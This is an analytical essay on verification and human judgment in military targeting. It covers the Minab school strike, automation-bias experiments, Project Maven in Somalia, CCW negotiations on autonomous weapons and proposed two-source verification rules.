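Commanders do have a case for speed on the first day, because a surprise attack may have to hit air defences, missile launchers and headquarters within hours, before the enemy disperses or fires back. Keeping thousands of files current also takes people, whom Shanahan could hardly find in 2017. These limits are a reason to check the most dangerous targets first and leave the rest until later. Nobody has publicly claimed that this building had to be destroyed on the first morning. If the staff had no time to check it, CENTCOM could have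 struck the rest of the compound and left the building for the second day.

The hour of the attack also mattered. Hitting an empty school at night would have been a much smaller mistake than hitting a full one at ten in the morning. Planners may have chosen the time to achieve surprise, and if they thought the building was military, they may have wanted people in it. But when a target is fixed and its file is old, striking when fewer people are likely to be around is a simple way to limit the harm from undetected errors.

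### The breach of Article 57 and the question of a war crime

Legal writers largely agree that the planners failed in their duty to verify. Just Security argues that "everything feasible" requires at least reasonably current data, and that a file on a fixed site that is years out of date doesn't meet this standard when unclassified images showed the change. It says the failure occurred in target development. A military lawyer reviewing the file would not have found the mistake, because the review would have started from the same label. The Asser Institute stresses that the answer depends on the circumstances, and thinks the circumstances here suggest a failure to verify.

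Gbele extends the duty to verify targets to the software. She draws on Wolf's argument that verification applies at every stage where an error can enter, and concludes that if Maven was in use, the process fell short when it classified the building. Commanders would then have to examine a system's reliability as well as its recommendations. This reading of Article 57 is persuasive, but her main conclusion about the school doesn't depend on it, because a planner using a paper list with a ten-year-old label would have had the same duty to check the building again.

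Whether the strike was a war crime is much more disputed. According to Just Security, a prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, would probably fail, because the statute requires intent and knowledge and nobody in the chain seems to have known that the building was a school. But in September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes the mission as reasoning that the United States had acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". The State Department dismissed the mission's report as not credible, according to Crust News.

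Several lawyers also found the mission's analysis unpersuasive. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects it, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case. One difficulty is that the label "indiscriminate" seems at odds with a finding that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. The label has some precedent, since the European Court of Human Rights called the attack on flight MH17 indiscriminate because nobody had verified the target. But that ruling concerned a state's responsibility, and a criminal conviction requires proof of what particular people knew.

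Just Security considered a case against commanders unlikely without evidence that someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. The warnings that CNN reported could supply part of that evidence. A commander who approves a target list after reading that its data is years old has at least been told of a risk. But a general warning about a database is much less specific than a message that one of the buildings is full of children. It supports a charge of recklessness better than one of intent, so the strength of a case would depend largely on which of the two a court required.

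Just Security considers American military law, which makes negligent dereliction of duty an offence for anyone in uniform, a more realistic route. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular person had a duty to keep the entry current or to check it, knew or should have known of that duty, and failed to carry it out. The prosecutor would not have to show that anyone meant to hit a school. This case could be difficult to prove too, because the analyst who noticed the change in 2019 had recorded it, and with no link between the two databases, it may have been nobody's job to copy the note across.

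## What experiments and strike data show about human checks under time pressure

Investigators reportedly listed overreliance on AI among the causes of the Minab strike. One strike can't show how often people follow software when it is wrong, or whether a short deadline makes them more likely to. Researchers have tested the first question fairly directly with simulated targets, but the evidence on deadlines is weaker. Data from real strikes add little, because armies seldom disclose how long anyone spent on a target or whether software proposed it.

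### Giving up a right answer

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments framed as simulated drone missions, the first with 135 students and the second with 423 American adults online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own view, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

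The robot gave random advice, which disagreed with half of the first answers. When it disagreed, the students changed their answer 58% of the time and the online group 67%. The students' first answers were 72% correct, but their accuracy fell to 54% in the rounds where the robot disagreed. The online group's accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than chance. When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their answer and felt about 16 percentage points more confident in it.

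Deferring to an adviser is not foolish in itself. Suppose a person is right with probability *p*, the adviser is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree about a choice between two answers, the odds that the adviser is the one who is right are

*q*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *q*)),

which is greater than 1 whenever *q* is greater than *p*. The participants should therefore have switched if they had good reason to think the robot was better at the task. The online group did think so, rating its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. But they had no evidence for this. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and nobody told them after a round who had been right. Officers who approve strikes can be in a similar position, because it may take days or longer to find out whom a missile killed.

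The experiments do not measure the effect of haste, since participants could take as long as they liked to decide. They also tested memory for symbols, which Holbrook and colleagues stress is nothing like how soldiers identify targets. Participants were not chosen for military experience, and an army would be unlikely to field an adviser that guesses. So the results show how readily people trust an untested machine when they are unsure, but not how often a trained reviewer would approve a wrong target.

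### Nine countries and West Point

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, described as extensively tested or as still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after seeing it. Some rounds had no recommendation, for comparison.

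Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, a much lower rate than in the drone experiments. But about half of the recommendations must have agreed with the first answer. If people switched only when contradicted, they gave way in roughly 46% of disagreements. With AI advice, switching was most common among people with a little background in AI, at 25%, compared with 20% among those with the least and 16% among those with the most.

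A weakness of this study is that most participants could barely do the task. In the untimed practice rounds, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is almost guessing has little reason to keep an answer, and switching includes changes from wrong to right. The 23% therefore measures how much advice influences people, but doesn't show how often automation bias led them into error.

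In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, done in 2022. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Those rounds include ones where the AI was right, so the figures understate the risk from a wrong recommendation. A statistical model estimated that when the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

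The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, switching nearly twice as often when it was described as extensively tested. This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, with 77% correct during practice against 52% for the public. The difference remains after statistical adjustment for this, but the comparison can't show which part of a cadet's education caused it. It also provides little evidence about how a tired analyst would behave after years of using software that is usually right. An earlier review cited in the paper found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies.

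Both groups also failed to adopt correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because the number of rounds analysed is about what one would expect if it included those where the AI agreed with the first answer, leaving nothing to change. But too much distrust can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

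A small change in the question may also change how much people trust a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, participants who received a robot's advice on moral dilemmas often questioned its authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." An officer might therefore question software's advice on whether a strike is worth the civilian deaths, but accept its identification of the people in the house without question.

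### Whether less time means more deference

Neither of the military tasks isolates the effect of time. In the harder rounds of the aircraft task, the researchers both shortened the time limit and hid more of the aircraft. People switched more often in these rounds, by about three percentage points, but either change could have caused this.

Better evidence comes from other kinds of work, such as face matching. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people comparing faces rely more on software when they are rushed. The paper also describes earlier work in which people working without software were about 60% accurate when they saw the faces for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90% accurate with two seconds or no limit. Rushed reviewers who follow the software more may partly be responding sensibly to having seen less. But if they are supposed to catch the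 software's mistakes, following it defeats the purpose even when it is a sensible response.

Some experiments have found that time pressure reduces reliance on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on pathologists' use of AI, notes that time limits increased dependence on automation in some experiments and reduced it in others. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people with more time were more likely to replace their first answer with the AI's.

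These results may be compatible, because people need time both to form a view of their own and to reconsider it when someone disagrees. A deadline will probably make them take the machine's view if they haven't formed one, but may make them keep their own without thinking about the advice if they have. Consistent with this explanation, *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that participants who deliberated longer were better at holding on to a right answer against a wrong AI, but worse at accepting correct advice. People also tended to defer more to a wrong AI when the stakes were higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. If that tendency is real, officers may not resist bad advice simply because lives depend on it.

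Tiredness may matter as much as the length of each review. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* tested people searching for undersea threats with and without software that flagged possible targets. The software did not improve their detection or classification when they were alert. When tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. A rule that reviewers must be sure before approving a strike would therefore give less protection at the end of a long shift.

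None of these experiments reproduces the task officers described in Gaza, where they reportedly spent about 20 seconds reviewing a name and a score. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such short reviews were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders accepted. Either way, an experiment testing the effect of review time would have to give reviewers more to examine than a name and a score. Even then, extra time may not help, as the Kabul strike showed.

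### Recording a judgment first

One simple safeguard is to make reviewers write down their own answer before they see the machine's. Both the drone and the aircraft experiments did this, but the students and the online group still abandoned most of their answers when the robot disagreed, so the safeguard is not enough on its own. Students who kept their answer had rated their confidence in it at 66% on average, compared with 49% for those who changed it.

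The experiments with drones and aircraft had no group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much worse the results might have been without the safeguard. *First Impressions* (2026) compares the effects of AI summaries read before and after customers' reviews, though for shoppers rather than military operators. The summaries influenced people most when read first, and often had no effect on people who had already read the reviews.

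The shoppers may have resisted because they could remember the evidence they had read and compare it with the summary, whereas the drone participants had only a fading memory of a picture. If so, recording a judgment first protects a reviewer who has examined real evidence but does little for one who has guessed. In that case, a reviewer should see the images and intercepts and write down what they show before learning the software's classification.

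*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes a trial in which people under time pressure responded faster, and were about as accurate, when the AI's advice came before their own decision. Armies will therefore be tempted to show the advice first, which is a good choice for many jobs. But a second check should be judged by how many of the machine's false positives the reviewer catches. Average accuracy doesn't measure this, because two groups can make the same number of errors while only one of them repeats the machine's errors.

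Holbrook and colleagues suggest giving people time to deliberate before the advice appears and showing advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals, so the effect may be smaller in a strike cell.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Field data could show whether any of this affects who dies. In November 2026, The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars published an analysis, reported by Namir Shabibi, of American strikes in Somalia, where the United States fights the Islamist insurgent group al-Shabaab. The analysis compares the two years before Project Maven arrived there with the two years after. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version on Airwars' site, takes the arrival date, December 2017, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths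 Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the rate per strike can be calculated.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.5 times |

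Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher rate, which may be due to chance rather than a lasting change. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by six or seven percentage points, but with so few strikes the margin of error is about eleven points.

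The main difficulty is that the rules also changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed the near-certainty requirement for strikes there. Reported strikes then increased sharply, according to Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia*. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

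In 2019, officials at US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs the campaign, gave another explanation for the increase in strikes. They said Somali forces were fighting more and had become better at using information from raids to develop targets (*AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019). If so, ground intelligence increased along with the use of software. AFRICOM would not say whether Somali forces gave it the locations of targets, so outsiders cannot tell how many strikes had a check from people on the ground.

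The Intercept acknowledges these problems and says the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes firm conclusions "nigh impossible". It also says there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This fairly answers people who claim the software protects civilians, such as the Palantir spokesperson who replied to the article, but the figures do not show that Maven increased harm either.

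Looking only at deaths per strike would not solve the problem. Maven is meant to find more targets faster, so some of the extra strikes may be an effect of the software. Adjusting for the number of strikes removes that effect, but without the adjustment researchers may attribute to the software strikes that the new rules allowed. They have to decide whether to measure how the software changes the danger to civilians from each strike or from the whole campaign.

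### How well the software recognised things

Public figures on Maven's accuracy are old and hard to interpret. According to Manson, whom Bot Mutiny cites, the first generation of models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since the models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. They also don't separate missed objects from false detections, which matters because falsely detecting a weapon can get someone killed, while missing a lorry wastes an opportunity for the army.

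Later claims about the system concern speed and staffing more than errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. Even if the two cells hit equally good targets, the smaller one has far fewer people who might recognise a mistake. The first generation of the software was poor, but today's may be better because image recognition has improved greatly since 2017.

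Even a model that finds every car in a valley does not establish who is driving them.

### A vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in Syria. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old man named Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the men, killing both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

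The software correctly detected a vehicle. The commander needed to know whether the people in it threatened the raid, and nothing published shows what he asked or could see. He was near enough that somebody in his force might have checked the vehicle by eye. If he relied only on the sensor, the attack was based on one source.

The commander probably had very little time. An unknown vehicle close to a raid could bring fighters or a bomb, and his soldiers might have died if he waited. The raid created the urgency, but the vehicle's movement determined how long he had. The Maven software affected which vehicle came to his attention. Most American sensors were watching the compound, and without Maven the men might have driven past unnoticed. But this is not a proven case of automation bias, because a human observer who spotted the car might have prompted the same order.

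The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, with Manson's book, so anyone who studied the strike in the seven years before that would have counted it as a strike without AI.

### Separating speed, software and policy

An experiment could separate the three causes that are tangled together in Somalia. Trained analysts would judge realistic target files whose true answers the researchers know, and the researchers would vary three things independently:

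- Speed: 20 seconds or ten minutes for each file.
- Software: no recommendation, or one that is wrong at a known rate.
- Policy: an instruction to approve a target on reasonable certainty, or only on near certainty.

Because the experiment would include all eight combinations, comparing all the short reviews with all the long ones would isolate the effect of speed, and the other two factors could be isolated the same way. It would also show whether the factors reinforce one another, for instance if short reviews do harm only when software is present. A further group could record its judgment before seeing the recommendation, and another could ask a simulated observer on the ground a question.

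Such an experiment need not be large. Suppose a short deadline doubles the rate at which analysts approve a wrong recommendation, from 8% to 16%. Detecting this by the usual statistical standards would take about 510 judgments of wrong recommendations, half of them rushed. If each analyst judged ten, the experiment would need somewhat more than 51 analysts, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Testing whether speed and software reinforce each other would take several times as many. A limitation of either experiment is that the analysts would know nobody will die.

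Real strikes need a different method. If some units received the software earlier than others while the same rules applied to all of them, researchers could compare the changes in civilian harm per strike, *H*:

effect of the software = (*H* after − *H* before, units with it) − (*H* after − *H* before, units without it).

A new rule that affected both groups equally would cancel out when the groups are compared. Such a comparison is difficult for Somalia because, according to Shabibi, Maven reached Somalia, Iraq and Syria in the same month. Researchers could instead study the nine months between the new rules and the software's arrival, but AFRICOM counted only 35 strikes in all of 2017. If one in seven harmed civilians, there would be five cases, far too few for a useful comparison.

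An army could learn more from its own files by randomly selecting some targets that can wait for an extra check. A new analyst or a person on the ground, unaware of the first answer, would do the check, and the army would count how often it overturned the label. Random selection matters because commanders otherwise send doubtful files for review, which makes review appear to be associated with error. The count would estimate the false positives among the remaining targets, and nobody would face a greater risk than under the existing procedure. Each file would also have to record whether software proposed the target, how long the review lasted and which rule applied.

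Outsiders would need both those records and a reliable count of the dead, but in Somalia they have less information than before. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* that in 2025 AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, though it had acknowledged 106 airstrikes in 2026 by 3 December.

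## Proposed rules on human judgment and verification

An army can order its analysts to write down their own view before they see the software's output, but the next commander can cancel that order. A treaty or statute would be harder to undo. However, proposals for binding rules tend to treat four different demands as one: that a human decides on the attack, that the target is verified, that two independent sources support the verification, and that one of those sources is a person on the ground. The Israeli officer who reportedly spent about 20 seconds approving each name met little more than the first demand. A weapon that identified a warship by radar and again by the sound of its engines might meet the second and third without a human deciding on the attack.

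### The rolling text on autonomous weapons

The most developed international draft comes from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. From 2024 to 2026 its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked from a "rolling text", which the Dutch chair revised as the talks went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version dated 18 December, stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for these weapons to comply with international law.

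The December text did not define the phrase, but it listed measures that states "should" take. These include having a human assess the legal obligations, limiting the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks, making sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, and trying to prevent automation bias. The list does not address the number of sources used to identify a target or where an observer has to stand.

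It is also unclear when the human has to exercise this judgment. In 2025 the chair asked delegations whether a human could exercise it indirectly, before the system selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If so, an officer has arguably done enough by studying a valley, deciding that only enemy vehicles are likely to enter it and switching the weapon on, even though the officer has not verified the lorry that the weapon hits two hours later.

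Pakistan's delegation defined the phrase more clearly at a meeting in September 2025. It said that human judgment covers whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions, and that human control is the power to act on those judgments by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. Under this definition, a person would be responsible for the conclusion drawn from verification, but the evidence that person needs would remain unspecified.

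The version of 5 June 2026 still required human judgment and control. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. It also required states to be able to predict, trace and explain what the weapon does. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) had criticized the December version for removing this language and for containing no clear ban on weapons that lack human control.

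### What the experts adopted in September

The group held its last meeting from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one. The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September, and states adopted a weaker text by consensus the next day, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office.

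*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, compares the result with the June text. It lists several losses, including the requirements of predictability and explainability, the limit on the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself, and a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Russia, India and Israel had called terms such as "traceability" unclear. The United States thought the ban on unpredictable effects duplicated another paragraph. Austria replied that the ban had stood in the text for a long time without objection and fully reflected existing law.

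Hankyoreh 21 also lists as lost a rule that a weapon may not substantially change its target or mission parameters without a human's approval. Some form of the rule may have survived, because on the last day Türkiye still referred to a paragraph about parameters that a human had authorised beforehand.

The loss of traceability may matter most to anyone trying to establish whether two checks were independent. A representative of the University of Nottingham had offered the group a workable definition: recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions so that someone can reconstruct them later. Investigators need this record to find out whether a second source merely repeated the first.

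The group also argued over word order. Portugal, Pakistan and others wanted "human judgement and control", while their opponents wanted "control and human judgement", which leaves open whether a machine could exercise the control. Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to apply to both words. The opponents' version prevailed. On the last day, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood the phrase to set no new legal standard and not to require constant direct human control over a weapon. Other states may read the phrase more strictly, so the consensus settled little about what it requires.

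### The Review Conference and the systems left out

The September report is not binding. It recommended that the treaty's Review Conference endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how to continue. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, despite what it had lost. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states proposed starting those negotiations.

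The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Because the conference decides by consensus, a single state can block a stronger outcome. The United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Russia's position at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia called human control important, but saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide what form that control should take.

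Even a binding version would not cover most of the strikes that have killed civilians by mistake. On the last day of the experts' talks, the chair explained that the text excludes weapons aimed at a "specific group of targets", meaning a group chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. The text does cover a weapon if people give it only a category, such as enemy tanks, and the weapon identifies which objects belong to that category. It therefore does not cover a missile that planners send to a chosen building, even if their information about the building is old.

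Decision-support systems also fall mostly outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded this about an earlier version of the rolling text. The final wording may cover slightly more. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari points out that the group replaced "functionally integrated" components with components "operating together". A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not functionally integrated with it, because the battery can fire without the data. Under the new wording, sensors and analytical software in a loose network might count as parts of an autonomous weapon because they can contribute to an attack. The chair thought the change made no real difference.

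On either reading, a database that gives an officer a name to approve is not an autonomous weapon. The text would not have applied to Lavender as officers described it or to the file on the school in Minab.

### American rules and the hearing of September 2026

The January 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its best-known requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as "context-appropriate", the term used in Geneva.

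The directive is more exact about the weapon itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A weapon that changes how it operates, for instance through machine learning, must be tested again.

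These are sensible rules about whether a weapon behaves as its users expect. They would have made little difference at Minab, where the missiles hit the building the planners had chosen, because testing a missile does not check the database that supplies its target.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 made a related criticism. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that they said human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The experiments on automation bias and the accounts from Gaza support this criticism.

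A law that responded to this could take several forms, and they would not have worked equally well at Minab:

- A rule requiring human approval would have changed nothing, because commanders had approved the targets.
- A limit on the age of data could have stopped the strike, depending on what it covered. The imagery was reportedly recent enough to show the school, so a limit on the age of pictures might only have led somebody to order a new one and file it under the old label. A limit on the time since anyone last established what the building was for would have exposed the problem.
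- A duty to verify each fixed target again before a campaign would have given the best chance of catching the error, provided that the reviewers did not start from the existing label.

Neither the directive nor the Geneva text contains the combination of checks that would make up a two-stage process.

| Text | A human decides | Someone verifies the target | Two independent sources | A ground check |
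|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Disputed | Yes, as far as feasible | Not as such | Only where feasible and needed, on a strong reading |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | "Judgement and control", with a legal assessment by a human | Through existing law | No | No |
| Experts' report, September 2026 | "Control and human judgement" | Through existing law | None in the chair's summary | None in the chair's summary |
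| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels" of judgment | Tests the weapon, not the evidence for a target | No | No |

### Whether the law already requires a human

Some lawyers think that new rules on human decisions would only spell out existing law. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that nobody may delegate legal assessments to a machine, and suggests that an operator must finish verifying before launching an autonomous weapon. Article 57 supports this to some extent, since it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and only people can owe a legal duty. The rolling text likewise stated that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, whom Sari cites, go further and argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because armies have an obligation to exercise discretion in war.

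Other scholars read Article 57 as requiring an army to separate military targets from civilian ones reliably, whether a person or a machine performs each step. On this reading, if a sensor distinguished tanks from tractors better than any available soldier, insisting on the soldier would put more farmers at risk. Israel made a similar but narrower argument in Geneva. It said the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from information available before an attack, but does not require foreseeing the weapon's own effects before using it.

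The argument that only people can owe a duty shows who answers for a mistake, but it doesn't show that a person must carry out every step. Gunners have long relied on instruments to identify their targets. The argument from reliability needs figures that armies seldom have. An error rate measured on a test range is a poor guide to the error rate in a town where fighters wear civilian clothes, and an army that never goes back to see whom it killed cannot know whether its process works.

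Sari's analysis complicates the ICRC's position. He argues that the duty to verify continues after launch, which would mean the operator can't complete it beforehand. But the weapon doesn't do all the verification either, because people choose the category of target and the weapon searches for members of it. Sari therefore treats verification as a set of tasks divided between operators and machines.

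How much this matters depends on the target. If a commander decides that enemy tanks are lawful targets in a desert where no civilians live, a person has already done nearly all the legal reasoning, and a weapon that matches shapes to a stored profile mostly settles a question of fact. Before attacking a house, the weapon would have to determine whether fighters were using the building that afternoon and whether that use made it a military objective, so the commander would be delegating the legal assessment as well as the search. The ICRC's ban on delegation is therefore workable for tanks and would rule out autonomous attacks on most houses, which is probably the right limit.

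Existing law is best read as requiring people to remain responsible for verification and to design a process they have good reason to trust. It does not clearly require a person to look at every target just before every attack. Even if it did, that person could lawfully rely on a single source when nothing more was feasible. A state that wants to require two sources therefore has to write that into a rule.

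### What a two-stage rule could look like

A general rule would need to be short enough for a commander to apply. One version would allow an attack only if two current reports from independent sources confirmed the target, and at least one came from a person who could observe what made it a military target. A human with access to both reports and the authority to refuse the attack would then decide.

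This would be unworkable if applied to every target. A warship far out at sea needs no witness on the shore. The most useful exception depends on the kind of target, and the ICRC has made a suitable distinction for a different purpose. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. Its example of an object that is not military by nature is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes.

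The December text had a provision limiting autonomous weapons to "military objects", which the ICRC understood to mean objects that are military by nature. The July draft of the experts' report no longer contained this provision. The ICRC also wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it doubts that such weapons could recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering.

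An army could use the same distinction to decide when it needs a ground check. For an object that is military by nature, two remote sources would normally be enough. For a building that is military only through its use, or for a person in civilian clothes, the rule would require an observer nearby, because remote sensors leave the most doubt about these targets. This would send scarce observers to the targets that need them, though the rule would still have to deal with decoys, captured vehicles and tanks in museums.

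### Incoming missiles

Of the hard cases, a missile flying toward a ship is the easiest to settle. If it flies at 300 metres a second and the crew first detects it 18 kilometres away, it will arrive in one minute. Nobody can send an observer in that time, and the crew may die if they stop to discuss the radar picture.

Navies already leave this decision to machines. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980, can search for, track and fire at a threat without an operator's input during the engagement, as Sari describes. The US Navy developed it, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. Such systems have mostly fired at missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Exempting them from the ground check there would add almost no risk to civilians, and the human judgment could come earlier, when the crew decides whether to switch the gun on and in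 which directions it may fire.

The exemption should be narrow. The crew of the USS Vincennes also thought they were defending their ship when they shot down an airliner. An object skimming the waves at high speed is almost certainly a missile, but an aircraft that climbs slowly and doesn't answer the radio could be civilian. A rule could exempt objects whose speed and path no civilian craft would have, and require a second remote source, such as civil flight data, for everything else in the air.

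### Fleeting targets

A strict rule is harder to defend when the target will soon disappear. If three trucks are about to enter a city, the army may lose its only chance to stop them by making a second check. Whether the check is worth that risk depends on how likely the trucks are to escape and how much harm a mistake would do.

Let *p* be the probability that the target is lawful, *A* the value of hitting it if it is, and *H* the harm of hitting it if it is not. A second check confirms a share *c* of real targets and wrongly confirms a share *f* of civilian ones, and there is a chance *e* that the target leaves in the meantime. An immediate attack is worth *pA* − (1 − *p*)*H* on average. Waiting, and attacking only if the check confirms the target, is worth (1 − *e*)(*pcA* − (1 − *p*)*fH*). Waiting is therefore better when

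(1 − *p*)*H*(1 − (1 − *e*)*f*) > *pA*(1 − (1 − *e*)*c*).

In an invented case, the army is 80% sure of its target, and the check confirms 90% of real targets and wrongly confirms 10% of civilian ones. If the target has a 50% chance of escaping, waiting is better once the harm of a mistake exceeds about 2.3 times the value of the target. If the chance of escape is only 10%, waiting is better once the harm exceeds about 0.8 times the value. Under the simplified version of Schmitt and Schauss's formula, the army could attack immediately until the harm reached four times the value. So even when the target has a 50% chance of escaping, an immediate attack can pass that test although waiting would do more good.

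Nobody can really measure these values, and no crew will do the sum, but it shows what a fair exception should depend on. A moving target is not enough to justify one. If a drone can follow the trucks, they are less likely to escape, and the case for firing at once is weaker. The case for an exception is strongest when the trucks are about to attack people, because people may be killed within minutes if the trucks are let go.

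Some checks are also quick. A ground controller who can see the road can answer in seconds, and a guard at the last checkpoint might know what the trucks were carrying. A rule could require the army to ask any reliable observer already in contact with it, but not to find a new one.

### Targets that no observer can reach

A strict rule would effectively ban attacks on buildings deep inside hostile territory. Advocates can answer this objection by accepting a substitute for the observer on the ground. At Minab, that could have been a new satellite image read together with the school's website.

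The substitute could become a formality. A second drone over the same roof, for example, would formally be a second source but not an independent check. To count, a substitute should bear on the fact that makes the target military, and it should not come from the first source or from someone who already knew what the first source had reported. An intercepted conversation about loading rockets into a warehouse might qualify, but the phone's location alone would not.

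Where no such substitute exists and no friendly forces are in immediate danger, the attacker should not strike. Rogers reached a similar conclusion about aircrew who cannot safely identify a target. In Gaza, this rule would have let some fighters escape, some of whom might have killed Israeli soldiers. A state that adopts the rule has to accept such losses openly, because commanders will want an explanation when their soldiers are killed by someone they were forbidden to attack.

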